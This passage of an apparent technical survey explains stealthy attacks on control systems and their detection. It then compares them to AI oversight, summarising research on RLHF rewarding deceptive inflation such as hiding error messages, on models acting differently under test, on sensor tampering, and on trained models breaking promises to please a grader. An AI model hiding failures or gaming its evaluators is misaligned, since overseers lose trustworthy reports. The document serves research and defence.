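|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 | 1 per cent |
| 0.25 | 1.36 | 2.4 per cent |
| 1 | 2.36 | 8 per cent |
| 4 | 6.36 | 28 per cent |

A chi-squared test makes poor use of the watermark because it leaves out the random numbers. Testing whether each residual is correlated with the random number sent one sample earlier works better. With a watermark of variance 1 and a false-alarm probability of 1 per cent, this test detects about 95 per cent of replays within 50 samples. The watermark still makes the level vary more than twice as much as before. *Dual Rate Control* also reports this drawback, and notes that a plant with an unstable zero still allows an undetectable attack.

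A watermark exposes attacks that discard the genuine readings, but not attacks that add something to the genuine signals. In a linear plant, a false command or a bias changes the residual by the same amount with or without a watermark. The theorem on active monitors rests on this superposition argument. A covert attacker subtracts only the effect of the false commands, so the plant's response to the watermark still reaches the operator intact. Secrecy also matters, because an intruder who can read the commands and has a good model could calculate the response the operator expects.

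### Sampling more often or less predictably

A test signal passes through the same plant with or without an attack. By changing the plant, the sensors or the timing, the operator also changes the equations that the attack has to satisfy. Tsukamoto and colleagues conclude that making a change of this kind is the only way to counter a zero-dynamics attack.

The simplest change is to read the sensors more often than the controller updates its commands. False commands, like real ones, stay constant between updates, so the attacker cannot correct the output in between. In the earlier example, the command sets the rate of change of a cart's acceleration, and the cart's position is zero at every reading while it swings ever further. If the acceleration starts at 1 m/s², the first four extra readings, taken halfway through each second, are about 0.17, −0.64, 2.4 and −8.9 metres. With two readings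 per command, this cart has no zeros.

*Dual Rate Control* proves that enough extra readings make every actuator attack detectable. Attacks on actuators and sensors together also become detectable if one sensor is secure and the plant is observable from it. Faster sampling may also improve ordinary control, but it requires transmitting more data.

*Dual Rate Control* calls an attack stealthy if it can grow without limit while its effect on the monitored signals stays below a threshold. Removing the unstable zeros therefore guarantees an eventual alarm, but does not guarantee that the alarm comes before the attack does harm. For example, if the two stores are continuous processes and the sensor takes an extra reading halfway between commands, the hidden motion shifts that reading by only 0.6 per cent of x2. When x2 reaches its safe limit of 50, the shift is 0.29, which noise of variance 1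 easily hides. Faster sampling therefore works well against zeros that sampling created, such as the cart's, but may not expose attacks in time when the plant itself has a slow zero.

Tsukamoto and colleagues describe "enforced" zero-dynamics attacks, which exploit surplus actuators or differences in timing between actuators and sensors. If the actuators update several times between readings, an attacker can move the plant and cancel the effect before the next reading, even in a plant with no unstable zeros. To prevent this timing attack, the sensors have to be faster than the actuators.

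A defender can also make the sampling times unpredictable. *Switched Zero Dynamics Attacks on Sampled-Data Systems with Non-Uniform Sampling* (Wolleswinkel, Mazo and Ferrari, 2025) shows that attacks based on sampling zeros remain possible when the intervals between readings vary, but the attacker must know when the next reading will come. If the reading comes at a different time than predicted, the plant's output will not be at zero when it is measured. This defence fails if the attacker can learn the next sampling time, for example by intercepting it when the controller sends it over the network.

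Wolleswinkel and colleagues also propose sampling less often, which can remove unstable sampling zeros. This defense does not depend on secrecy, but it makes the controller respond less often, and a plant such as the cart keeps its unstable zero at any sampling rate. The researchers also cite earlier work on generalized holds, which can remove all the unstable zeros by varying the command between updates in a set pattern instead of keeping it constant.

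### Switching connections and changing parameters

In a network of vehicles or generators, the operator may be able to change which units exchange data or act on one another. This changes the input matrix B or the output matrix C. Tsukamoto and colleagues explain that a change in C reveals a zero-dynamics attack if none of the states the attack can use still gives zero output under the new C.

For the two stores, the hidden states lie along (1, 2), where a sensor that measures 2x1 − x2 reads zero. If the operator switches to a sensor that measures x1 + x2, the reading in these states is no longer zero. At step 30 of the usual attack, the state is about (8.7, 17.4), so the new sensor's reading is about 26 units from its expected value. Learning of the switch afterwards does not help the attacker, because the stores have already moved. An attacker who knows the schedule in advance would have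 to return the stores to zero before each switch, which limits the harm to what is possible between switches.

Tsukamoto and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the plant and the current network connections. In one simulation with six moving units, an attack stayed hidden until the network switched connections at 50 seconds, then appeared in the measurements. The system was controllable and observable, with no unstable zeros, both before and after the switch. The attack was of the enforced type, so checking each set of connections for unstable zeros would not have revealed the risk. To avoid switching to a network that is hard to control, Tsukamoto and colleagues choose connections by how well the operator can steer and observe the system, how little an attack can move it and how strongly an attack would show in the output.

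A moving-target defence alters the system over time so that the attacker's model becomes outdated. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* groups such defences with watermarking as active methods, though the two protect in different ways. Suppose the operator of the two stores can change the factor that multiplies x1 at each sample. An attacker who keeps using the old model then leaves a trace in the output, but one who learns the new factor can use the new zero.

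| Factor for x1 | Trace from an attack based on the old model | Zero available to an attacker who learns the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (unchanged) | None | 1.1, so the hidden motion grows |
| 0.4 | One-seventh of x2 | 1.2, so it grows faster |
| 0.7 | Half of x2 | 0.9, so it dies out |

Changing the factor to 0.4 helps only while the change is secret, and makes matters worse once the attacker learns of it. Changing it to 0.7 works whether or not the attacker knows. An operator designing a moving-target defense should therefore calculate the zeros of every configuration rather than rely on secrecy. Many physical plants also have no parameter that can be changed so freely, and any change may leave the controller badly tuned.

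### Two-way coding

The operator can achieve a similar effect without altering the plant. In *Two-Way Coding in Control Systems Under Injection Attacks*, Fang, Johansson and colleagues (2019) place one coding device beside the controller and another beside the plant. Each device mixes the outgoing signal with the incoming one, and the second reverses what the first does. If the network delivers both signals unchanged, the controller works as if the devices were absent, but an intruder on the network faces what looks like a different plant.

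In a simple version for the two stores, the device at the plant adds 5 times the received command to the reading before sending it. The device at the controller subtracts 5 times the command that the controller sent, so the two amounts cancel when there is no attack. If an intruder adds w to the command, the controller receives a reading that is too high by 5w, in addition to any effect of w on the stores. Under the usual attack, the average residual reaches 2.7 by step 5, when x2 is only 1.3.

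An intruder who learns the code can design an attack for the disguised plant instead. With a factor of 5, that plant has zeros at 0.9 and 0.2, so any hidden motion dies out. Fang and colleagues show that two-way coding can correct the effect of such an attack in the long run, under the additional assumption that multiplying the output by a constant and feeding it back can stabilize the plant. But if the device at the plant subtracted the received command once instead of adding it five times, the disguised plant would have two unstable zeros, and hidden motion would grow by about 22 per cent a step.

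Ordinary one-way coding, which scales each signal separately, cannot remove an unstable zero, because multiplying a zero output by any number still gives zero. Two-way coding works because the sensor reading also carries information about the command that arrived, so it needs a trustworthy device at the plant. A lost or delayed command would have the same effect as a false one, and an intruder who knows the code and controls both channels can still carry out a covert attack.

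### Detectors designed for the least visible attack

Detecting attacks that leave a small trace requires more sensitive detectors. A bias attack is hard to detect partly because a Kalman filter adapts to it. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection* therefore gives the detector its own observer, separate from the one used for control, and chooses that observer's gain L for detection. For each gain, the method finds the bias that does a given amount of harm with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence between normal and attacked residuals. It then looks for the gain that maximizes this smallest divergence.

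The best gain depends on when the operator wants to detect the attack. The table compares how three gains perform, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, against the earlier bias attack on the tank, which subtracts 3 cm from every reading.

| Gain of the detector's observer | Alarm probability on the first sample | Alarm rate after the residual settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (Kalman filter) | 32 per cent | 3 per cent |
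| 0.1 | 27 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 0 | 21 per cent | 21 per cent |

The Kalman filter is best at the start because it predicts most accurately, and the paper proves that this holds whichever sensors the attacker controls. Later it is the worst of the three because it has absorbed most of the bias. With a gain of zero, the estimator ignores the sensor readings and uses only the model, so it never adapts to false data but also never corrects for model errors.

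The paper tests its designs on a simulated building with six rooms and five sensors. The simulated attacker introduced a bias slowly, closing 1 per cent of the remaining gap to its final value at each sample. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, the Kalman filter took an average of 43.7 samples to detect the attack, the design for one step after the start took 29.2, and the long-run design took 25.0. The long-run design was also faster than a neural network trained on normal data and a further statistical test on a window of Kalman residuals. These comparisons changed when the model contained errors.

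| Error in the model | Kalman filter, false alarms | One-step design, false alarms | Long-run design, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 per cent | 0.50 per cent | 0.50 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 0.54 per cent | 0.58 per cent | 0.67 per cent |
| 15 per cent | 0.60 per cent | 0.85 per cent | 1.32 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 4.02 per cent | 6.00 per cent | 8.00 per cent |

The more sensitive designs need a more accurate model. They also address only sensor biases that are constant or approach a constant. They test each sample separately, so they do not accumulate evidence as a CUSUM does.

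### Comparing the plant's input with the expected command

*Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* addresses attackers who use live signals to compensate for an inexact model of the plant. The detector runs its own approximate model, with a controller that tracks the real plant's output. The controller's command approximates the input the real plant should have received. The difference between this command and the input the plant actually received converges to the false command. A neural network, trained during operation, estimates the false command so that the system can subtract it.

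In simulations of the four-tank plant, the model's tank areas were about 7 per cent too large and one outlet was 42 per cent too large. The attack emptied the tanks when the system did not respond. With the correction, the attack changed the hidden water levels by less than 0.5 per cent of the uncorrected amount, even with noisy sensors or a changing target. The paper reports a detection time of zero in each of these cases.

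That figure is less impressive than it looks because the paper counts an attack as detected when the residual becomes nonzero. It sets no false-alarm rate, and noise or an inexact model can make the residual nonzero without an attack. Like the input residual, the method also depends on a trusted measurement of the input at the plant, which removes much of the difficulty even without the neural network.

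### A forecaster that needs no model of the plant

*Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (Anand, Nguyen and Pappas, 2026) describes a detector that does not need a model of the plant. It uses TimesFM, a Google model trained on billions of data points from many kinds of time series, to predict each sensor's next reading from past readings, without training on the plant. The detector measures the normal size of the prediction errors during an attack-free period, then applies a chi-squared test. Readings that set off the alarm do not enter the forecaster's memory, so detected attacks cannot gradually change its predictions. The system runs alongside a conventional detector.

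Anand and colleagues tested the forecaster on a simulated power grid with 14 buses and 34 measurements, which included every bus frequency and line flow. They ran ten trials of each of two attacks. During a replay attack on every sensor, the conventional detector raised alarms only at the start, while the forecaster raised them throughout. The second attack was designed to stay below the conventional detector's threshold and triggered none of its alarms, but the forecaster detected it in every trial. The forecaster's false-alarm rate was somewhat too high in the replay test, which they attribute to a short calibration period.

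The replay was also easy to notice because it looped only 11 samples, about a fifth of a second of data. Such a short loop repeats often and may jump where the end meets the beginning. A longer recording might be harder to distinguish from normal operation.

In the main tests the attacker did not know that the second detector existed, so Anand and colleagues also tested an attacker who could query both detectors and adapt to them. On a simulated mass and spring with one sensor, this attacker shifted the state estimate by an average of 0.007, compared with 0.637 for an attacker who evaded only the conventional detector. The result is encouraging, but it comes from ten trials in which the attacker used a general-purpose search with only 20 rounds of improvement. A more capable search might have found a more harmful attack. Anand and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis to future work.

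If an attack leaves the sensor readings exactly as they would have been without it, no prediction method can detect it from those readings. Better prediction is therefore no substitute for placing a sensor where the attack would change its readings.

### Judging a detector by the harm it allows

Operators often compare detectors by how many known attacks they catch, but this reveals little about how they perform against an attacker who adapts to them. In 2016 Urbina and co-authors proposed measuring the worst harm an attacker can do without detection, for a given rate of false alarms. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) credits Urbina and co-authors with showing that stealthy attackers could do substantial damage despite the detectors then in wide use.

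The measure also shows how the gap between two detectors depends on the false-alarm rate. In the earlier plant with a = 0.9, a CUSUM with a bias of 1.5 allows about half the long-run estimation error of a chi-squared detector when both raise one false alarm per 100 samples. At one per 86,400, it allows little more than a quarter, because requiring fewer false alarms raises the bound on long-run error only for the chi-squared detector. At this lower rate, the CUSUM allows a larger push at a single moment, so the operator should check short-term harm as well.

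Physical limits on actuators can reduce the worst harm an attack can do, even if the attack goes undetected. If the pump on the two stores can change its rate by at most 10 units in either direction, x2 can never exceed 50 from rest, because a constant input of 10 would only bring it towards 50. This holds for every sequence of commands, hidden or not. However, the same limit applies to the controller, which may then respond too weakly to large disturbances. The guarantee depends on the plant being stable without control.

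Limits can also make recovery harder. *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* warns that an attacker may deliberately drive a car to its limits, where the controller has less influence and takes longer to recover. Tyres often reach their limit before the steering does, and the linear model then no longer describes the car, which makes both control and detection harder.

### Deciding which data sources to check first

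Large systems may combine so many data sources that nobody can protect or verify them all. Chebolu and colleagues rank sets of sources by how little evidence an attacker would leave per unit of harm. Let b be a small change to the sources in a set. The detector's response to b is Jb, where J is a matrix, and the effect of b on a decision is uᵀb, where u is a vector. A set's score is the smallest size of Jb over all changes with uᵀb = 1.

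For example, suppose two decisions each depend on a different source, and to the same degree. The detector responds with 1 unit per unit of change in the first source, but only 0.01 in the second. The scores are 1 and 0.01, so an attacker can do the same harm to the second decision while triggering a hundredth of the detector response. A score of zero indicates a blind spot, at least for small changes.

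The score was tested on recordings from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels. The detector caught 82.8 per cent of random corruptions of a single channel. But when sets of one to four channels were each paired with four possible decisions, it had a blind spot in 64.7 per cent of the combinations. A test with random faults would have missed this weakness almost entirely. The detector reduced 85 measured features to eight numbers, so many changes to the features had no effect on those numbers. A version that kept all 85 features had no blind spots.

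Ranking cases by the score helped find real failures, though not much more than a simpler method did. Of 680 held-out cases, 94 allowed an attack that made faulty equipment look healthier than it was without setting off the alarm. Within ten checks, the score found a median of four such cases, while a random order found none and ranking by how close each case already was to an alarm found two. The simpler method, which ranks cases only by how strongly the sources affected the decision, also found four, but the score also identifies changes that the detector barely registers.

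The score describes small changes at one operating point, so Chebolu and colleagues confirm each suspected failure by simulating a full attack. Calculating a score takes about 85 microseconds, roughly 70 times faster than searching for an attack, so it is practical to screen many sets of compromised sources before running simulations. They also used the score to decide where to add protection. In a model that predicts crop yields from five data sources, six of the 31 possible sets of compromised sources had a harmful blind spot. An independent check on the fertilizer data reduced the number to two, and a second check, on the planted area, eliminated both.

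## AI systems whose outputs look right to an overseer

AI researchers have studied a problem that resembles a stealthy attack. An overseer, a person or program that judges an AI system from some of its outputs, is often in the same position as the plant operator. For example, a user who asks an AI agent to install software may read the agent's final message but not the long series of commands it ran.

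An overseer sees only some of the consequences of what an AI system does, so bad conduct can look the same as good conduct and win the same approval. If developers train the system on that approval, training may favour conduct that merely looks right. The possibility that different conduct looks the same closely matches the definition of an undetectable attack, but the effect of training has no counterpart in control theory, where an attacker chooses the false signals.

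### What training on approval rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, people compare pairs of outputs and choose the one they prefer. A program learns to predict these preferences, and further training adjusts the language model to score well on the predictions. Earlier theory assumed that the people comparing outputs could see everything relevant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when those people see only part of it.

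In this model, each full history of events has a true value to the evaluator, called its return. The evaluator sees only an observation, such as a log file, and forms a belief about which histories could have produced it. The evaluator then judges the observation by its apparent return, which is the average return under that belief. If two observations differ in apparent return by d, the evaluator prefers the higher one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where β measures how consistently the evaluator chooses. With β equal to 1 and a difference of 2, the evaluator prefers the higher one 88 per cent of the time. When a given history always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns the apparent return instead of the true one.

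In one of their examples, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 6, a failure is worth −5, and half of all attempts succeed. The agent can also suppress error messages. A failure then leaves no trace in the log and is worth −6, because the user does not know about it. Skipping the installation is worth 0 and also leaves no trace. The true average return is 0.5 with normal logging and 0 with suppressed errors, so normal logging is best.

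If the log doesn't mention the package, and the evaluator thinks a skipped installation and a hidden failure are equally likely, the evaluator values the log at −3. A hidden failure therefore looks better than a visible one, which is worth −5. Suppressing errors appears to return 1.5, against 0.5 for normal logging, so RLHF trains the agent to suppress them. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to be more than 83 per cent sure that a log with no mention of the package hides a failure.

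Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The trained policy, or rule for choosing actions, has a higher apparent return than the truly best policy. Its overestimation error, the average amount by which the evaluator overrates what happened, is also higher, rising from 0 to 1.5 in the example.

They also define overjustification, in which the agent gives up some value to avoid being underrated. Suppose that another package installs correctly nine times out of ten, and that the normal log records errors but is silent on success. A silent success is worth 6. The agent can instead produce a long log that proves success, but the evaluator dislikes reading it, which lowers the value to 5. A failure is worth −4 and always shows in the log. The evaluator's trust is the probability they assign to a silent log meaning success rather than a skipped installation.

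| Conduct | True average return | Apparent return, 50 per cent trust | Apparent return, 90 per cent trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with the normal log | 5.0 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Install with the long log | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | 3.0 | 5.4 |

At 50 per cent trust, training favours the long log, which is overjustification, and at 90 per cent it favours skipping the work. The normal log doesn't look best at any level of trust, because skipping the work always produces a silent log, while honest attempts sometimes produce an error.

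Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not look optimal, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Apparent return minus true return equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The selected policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the optimal policy, so this difference is larger for the selected policy. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation or both. More overestimation together with a higher apparent return is deceptive inflation. Less underestimation together with a lower true return is overjustification.

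The theorem does not estimate how much value is lost, and it depends on the evaluator not knowing the agent's habits. An ideal reasoner who knew that the agent always attempts the installation and suppresses errors would interpret a log with no error messages as a failure worth −6, and so would evaluate error suppression correctly.

### What feedback leaves undetermined

Designers could try to correct for the evaluator's limited view. But even if they know exactly what the evaluator sees and believes, they can learn from the feedback only the average return across the histories that could have produced each observation, not the return of each history.

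In the installation example, a successful run produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, valuing success at 6 in both leads to the same choices as valuing it at 2 with normal logging and 10 with suppression, because the average is 6 either way. A learning program that inferred the values 2 and 10 would suppress errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator.

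Lang and colleagues call what the comparisons leave undetermined the ambiguity, written ker B ∩ im Γ. The matrix B turns the returns of all histories into the evaluator's average return for each observation, so ker B contains the changes in return that average to zero for every observation. The image im Γ contains the return functions that can be produced by giving each state a reward and adding up the rewards. If only zero belongs to both, comparisons determine the return function up to a constant. The mathematics resembles that of the two stores, where the sensor reads zero along (1, 2), although there the operator does not know the state, and here the learning program does not know what the evaluator wants.

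In four tests with a simulated evaluator, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because their theory had predicted an ambiguity in that test. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. In practice, the method is hard to apply because someone has to specify what a person believes after every possible observation, and people do not form beliefs about the entire state of a complicated computer system.

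### Giving a monitor the whole record

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the overseer more to observe instead of modelling the beliefs. An evaluator still scores only the outcome, but a second AI model, the monitor, reads the agent's full record and either points out a deception or reports that there is none. A verifier then checks the monitor's statement. The monitor gains c points for correctly identifying a deception, gets 0 for correctly reporting none, and loses c points otherwise. The agent loses an amount proportional to the monitor's score.

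With a perfect verifier, Li and colleagues prove that the agent and the monitor both end up honest if the expected penalty for deception is larger than the advantage the agent gets from the evaluator's errors. The agent that suppresses error messages gains 1 unit of apparent return and hides a failure in half its runs. A penalty of more than 2 for each hidden failure would remove the incentive. (Their theorem gives a sufficient condition, which asks for more than 3.)

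The verifier may also make mistakes, as long as its average score for any statement is off by less than c/2. When there is no deception, a correct all-clear should score 0 and a false accusation should score −c. Errors smaller than c/2 cannot reverse that order, so the monitor still does best by being accurate. The penalty must also remain large enough to deter the agent.

Li and colleagues tested the method on language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26.0 per cent more than the best alternative. Task success without deception was 15.3 per cent higher in question answering with a search tool and 39.8 per cent higher in simulated online shopping. The method still helped when the monitor was less capable than the agent.

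These results assume that the monitor receives a complete and genuine record, which an operator lacks when an intruder can alter the readings. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) finds that current AI systems are still fairly bad at concealing misbehaviour, but recommends treating their transcripts and other outputs as untrusted input.

### What behavioural tests can identify

Developers also test finished models before release, and passing a test raises the same difficulty as winning approval in training. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this as a problem of statistical identification. An alignment hypothesis describes how a model would behave in every possible interaction, but a test covers only a finite set of them. The test can verify a hypothesis only if no other hypothesis would give the same probabilities for everything the evaluator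 might record.

The definition resembles strict stealth, in which an attacked plant and a normal one produce readings with identical distributions. Santos-Grueiro's theorem concerns models that can detect some signal correlated with being tested and change their behaviour in response. Good test results show only that such a model belongs to a class of models that behave well under those test conditions, some of which would behave badly under others.

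If a model behaves the same way in tests and in use, and the test questions are a random sample of the questions it will get in use, then 3,000 answers without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 questions. If a signal lets its behaviour depend on whether it is being tested, the same result does not establish that failure rate for ordinary use. The dependence need not be strategic. Santos-Grueiro points out that a model that has merely overfitted to the style of test questions would look the same as one that behaves strategically.

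Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to comply when the text made the evaluation explicit and to behave differently when it did not. This shows that such a model can exist, but not that ordinary training tends to produce one. The theorem also requires that the hypotheses under consideration include models able to behave differently outside the test. Some such hypothesis will fit any finite set of observations, so the practical question is how plausible the unwelcome hypotheses are, and only evidence about real models can settle that. Tests can still find failures and measure compliance within the conditions they cover, and Santos-Grueiro does not conclude that they are useless.

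### When tampering is easier than the task

*Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the AI alignment theory group Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers a system that uses a powerful model of the world to pick actions it predicts will lead to good sensor readings. Corrupting the sensors would also produce good readings. If that is easier than achieving the goal, the system may pick actions that corrupt the sensors, even though nobody designed it to deceive.

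ARC hopes that the model arrives at its prediction differently when the sensors have been tampered with. Normally it predicts coherent readings because the sensors reflect a coherent world, whereas with tampering it predicts them because someone has designed false readings to look coherent. A method that could tell these mechanisms apart inside the model would expose tampering even when the predicted readings were identical.

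The Fermat test for prime numbers illustrates how this could fail. If n is prime, then aⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by n, for every whole number a. The test checks this for randomly chosen values of a. Nearly all numbers that pass are prime, but a few others, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. Suppose someone defines a prime as a number that passes for every a, then searches for a prime above 17 that is a multiple of 17. No such prime exists, but the search will still return 561. Similarly, a planner that searches for good readings under conditions that real success rarely meets may find mostly tampering.

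A better test shows that 561 is not prime. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, and dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67. If 561 were prime, the remainder for 2¹⁴⁰ would have to be 1 or 560, because those would be the only remainders whose squares leave 1. ARC did not know of any clear case in which two distinct mechanisms have the same result and no efficient test separates them, but it put the chance at only about 20 per cent that a general theorem excluding such cases is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. Mathematicians had the Fermat test for centuries before they found better ones, so a training process might find a good predictor without finding the test that exposes its false positives.

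If no efficient test exists, studying the inside of the model will not help. Developers would then have to make tampering harder than the task, for instance with many redundant sensors. ARC considers this plausible but uncomfortable, because safety would depend on the defenders staying ahead of the most capable systems. If the readings that count are the ones stored in a data centre, altering the stored record also defeats every sensor that feeds it.

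### Evidence from trained models

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences from a public chatbot-rating site. For the programs, the reward depended on passing two simple tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

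Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 programming students then judged outputs from before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version they were seeing. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
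|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9 and 58.5 per cent | 41.0 and 65.1 per cent |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8 and 48.2 per cent | 46.7 and 70.2 per cent |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3 and 45.7 per cent | 29.6 and 47.9 per cent |

Approval rose while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, people judging a choice between two answers were wrong more than half the time. The judges spent at least as long on the later outputs, so they were not taking less care. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, they got better at the tasks and misled people far less. This points to the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, as the cause.

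The study tested two tasks, using models that are small by 2026 standards and human judges working under time limits. Judges with more time or expertise might have done better. But nobody had instructed the models to mislead, so the study is good evidence that selecting for approval can produce misleading outputs even when developers don't intend it.

Wen and colleagues show that outputs can drift towards what convinces people, but they don't show what a model is aiming for when its outputs are good. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question. A reward-seeking model does what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, it behaves identically to a model that follows the developers' wishes.

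To test whose wishes a model follows, Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of the same model different beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs while the company's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. Both sets described both parties because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that everyone else wanted the same thing. A difference in behaviour between the copies then shows which party the model follows.

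They applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. In one task the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job.

| Snapshot | Broken promises, grader believed to reward completion | Broken promises, grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 per cent | 24 per cent |
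| Late in training | 87 per cent | 9 per cent |

The change in belief doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early snapshot and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. The pattern was similar in a second honesty task. The models also sided with the grader more on neutral matters of coding style as training went on, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. Their choices between users, leadership and the law changed little. Højmark and colleagues found the same tendency in models that others had trained to cheat on tests. In one of those models, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

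On models with known loyalties, the method correctly identified those trained to please a grader or the company's leadership, but on three of four sets of tasks a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The rise during training was also weak or uncertain on some tasks. The snapshots had received no safety training, so the figure of 87 per cent does not describe the o3 model that the public used. Even so, the comparison between snapshots is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. It also shows a way around Santos-Grueiro's theorem, which covers observers who see only inputs and outputs, because Højmark and colleagues altered the model itself and compared the results.

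### Where the comparison breaks down

The water tank's model specifies how an untampered tank can behave, so an operator can set a false-alarm rate and calculate the most harm an attack can do without raising alarms more often than that. No equation gives the normal output for an essay, a business plan or a large program. An overseer judges quality, and many different outputs are acceptable. "The output could have come from an untampered system" therefore has no exact meaning, and the bounds on harm do not apply. This is less of a problem when something outside the AI system can check the answer. For instance, an overseer can check a factorization of a large number by multiplying the factors, no matter how the system found them.

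Control theory's pessimistic conclusion about test signals does not carry over either, because it depends on superposition, which language models do not obey. A slightly different question can change the whole answer, and a change in belief altered how often the o3 snapshots broke their promises. Well-chosen tests may therefore reveal behavior that ordinary observation misses. But without superposition, test results are also harder to generalize. Two readings and a known input determine the state of the two stores and therefore every future reading, whereas no fixed number of test questions determines all of a language model's future answers.

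The attacker's position also differs. An intruder in a control system corrupts some components from outside, and the defences rely on the rest, such as a protected gauge or a majority of sound sensors. An AI system that misleads its overseer is both the plant and the possible opponent, since the same network does the work and reports on it. Querying several copies of the model does not replace independent gauges, because all the copies may share the same fault. However, developers can copy an AI system, rerun it from the same starting point and retrain it, which no operator can do with an intruder.

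The comparison with zero dynamics in particular is weaker than it first appears. An attacker can push a plant in a direction that the sensors miss, but training on approval does not push an AI system in directions the overseer cannot see, because moving in them leaves approval unchanged. Training rewards hidden conduct only when that conduct also improves the visible result. The agent that suppresses errors makes its results look better to the evaluator rather than leaving them unchanged, so it is closer to an intruder who falsifies readings than to one who exploits an unstable zero. The theorems of Lang and colleagues and of Santos-Grueiro also contain nothing like an unstable zero, where a small hidden deviation grows by itself at a fixed rate.

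### Looking inside as an extra sensor

Developers can record everything that happens inside a neural network as it runs, unlike plant operators, who have only a handful of gauges. But developers cannot fully interpret what they record. Many monitors read the model's written reasoning, which is easier. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found in pre-release tests that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening.

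*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives a similar reason for a change of direction at Anthropic. The company's interpretability team had long aimed to explain fully how neural networks work, but it now concentrates on research likely to help safety within about 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their outputs and written reasoning may reveal less than before. Google DeepMind's team described its own move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

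Monitors of a model's internal activity can detect things that its outputs do not show. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding from Anthropic's training of its model Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, such a monitor found signs that the model was taking a grader into account, even where neither the instructions nor the model's own text mentioned one.

A short calculation proves that an extra gauge on the two stores removes the hidden motion. There is no such proof for a monitor of a network's internal activity, which is calibrated on examples that may not resemble the case that matters. Wen and colleagues tested a detection method of this kind that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. On their own RLHF-trained model, it did little better than chance at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. That model may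 not have represented its errors as errors, in which case the detector had nothing to find. ARC's argument about indistinguishable mechanisms concerns an extreme version of this possibility.

If developers train a model to avoid setting off such a monitor, the monitor becomes part of the grader. The theorem of Lang and colleagues then applies to the grader's wider view, and any remaining gap between that view and the truth can again shape what the model learns. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping the monitor out of training, though they then get less use from it.

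### The case for using control theory

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that alignment research should make much more use of control theory. Perrier thinks much of that research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalize or compare. Control theory would require researchers to state what they measure, what they can change and what uncertainty they assume. Perrier also divides an AI system into ten layers, from physical hardware to society, so that researchers can specify where each safeguard acts and how it affects the others.

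As an illustration, Perrier models training as a linear system. The state w is the list of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each training step changes the weights by a chosen amount plus noise. A safety score y equals cᵀw plus more noise, where c is a known list of coefficients. A Kalman filter estimates the weights from the score, and a feedback rule keeps the score near its target.

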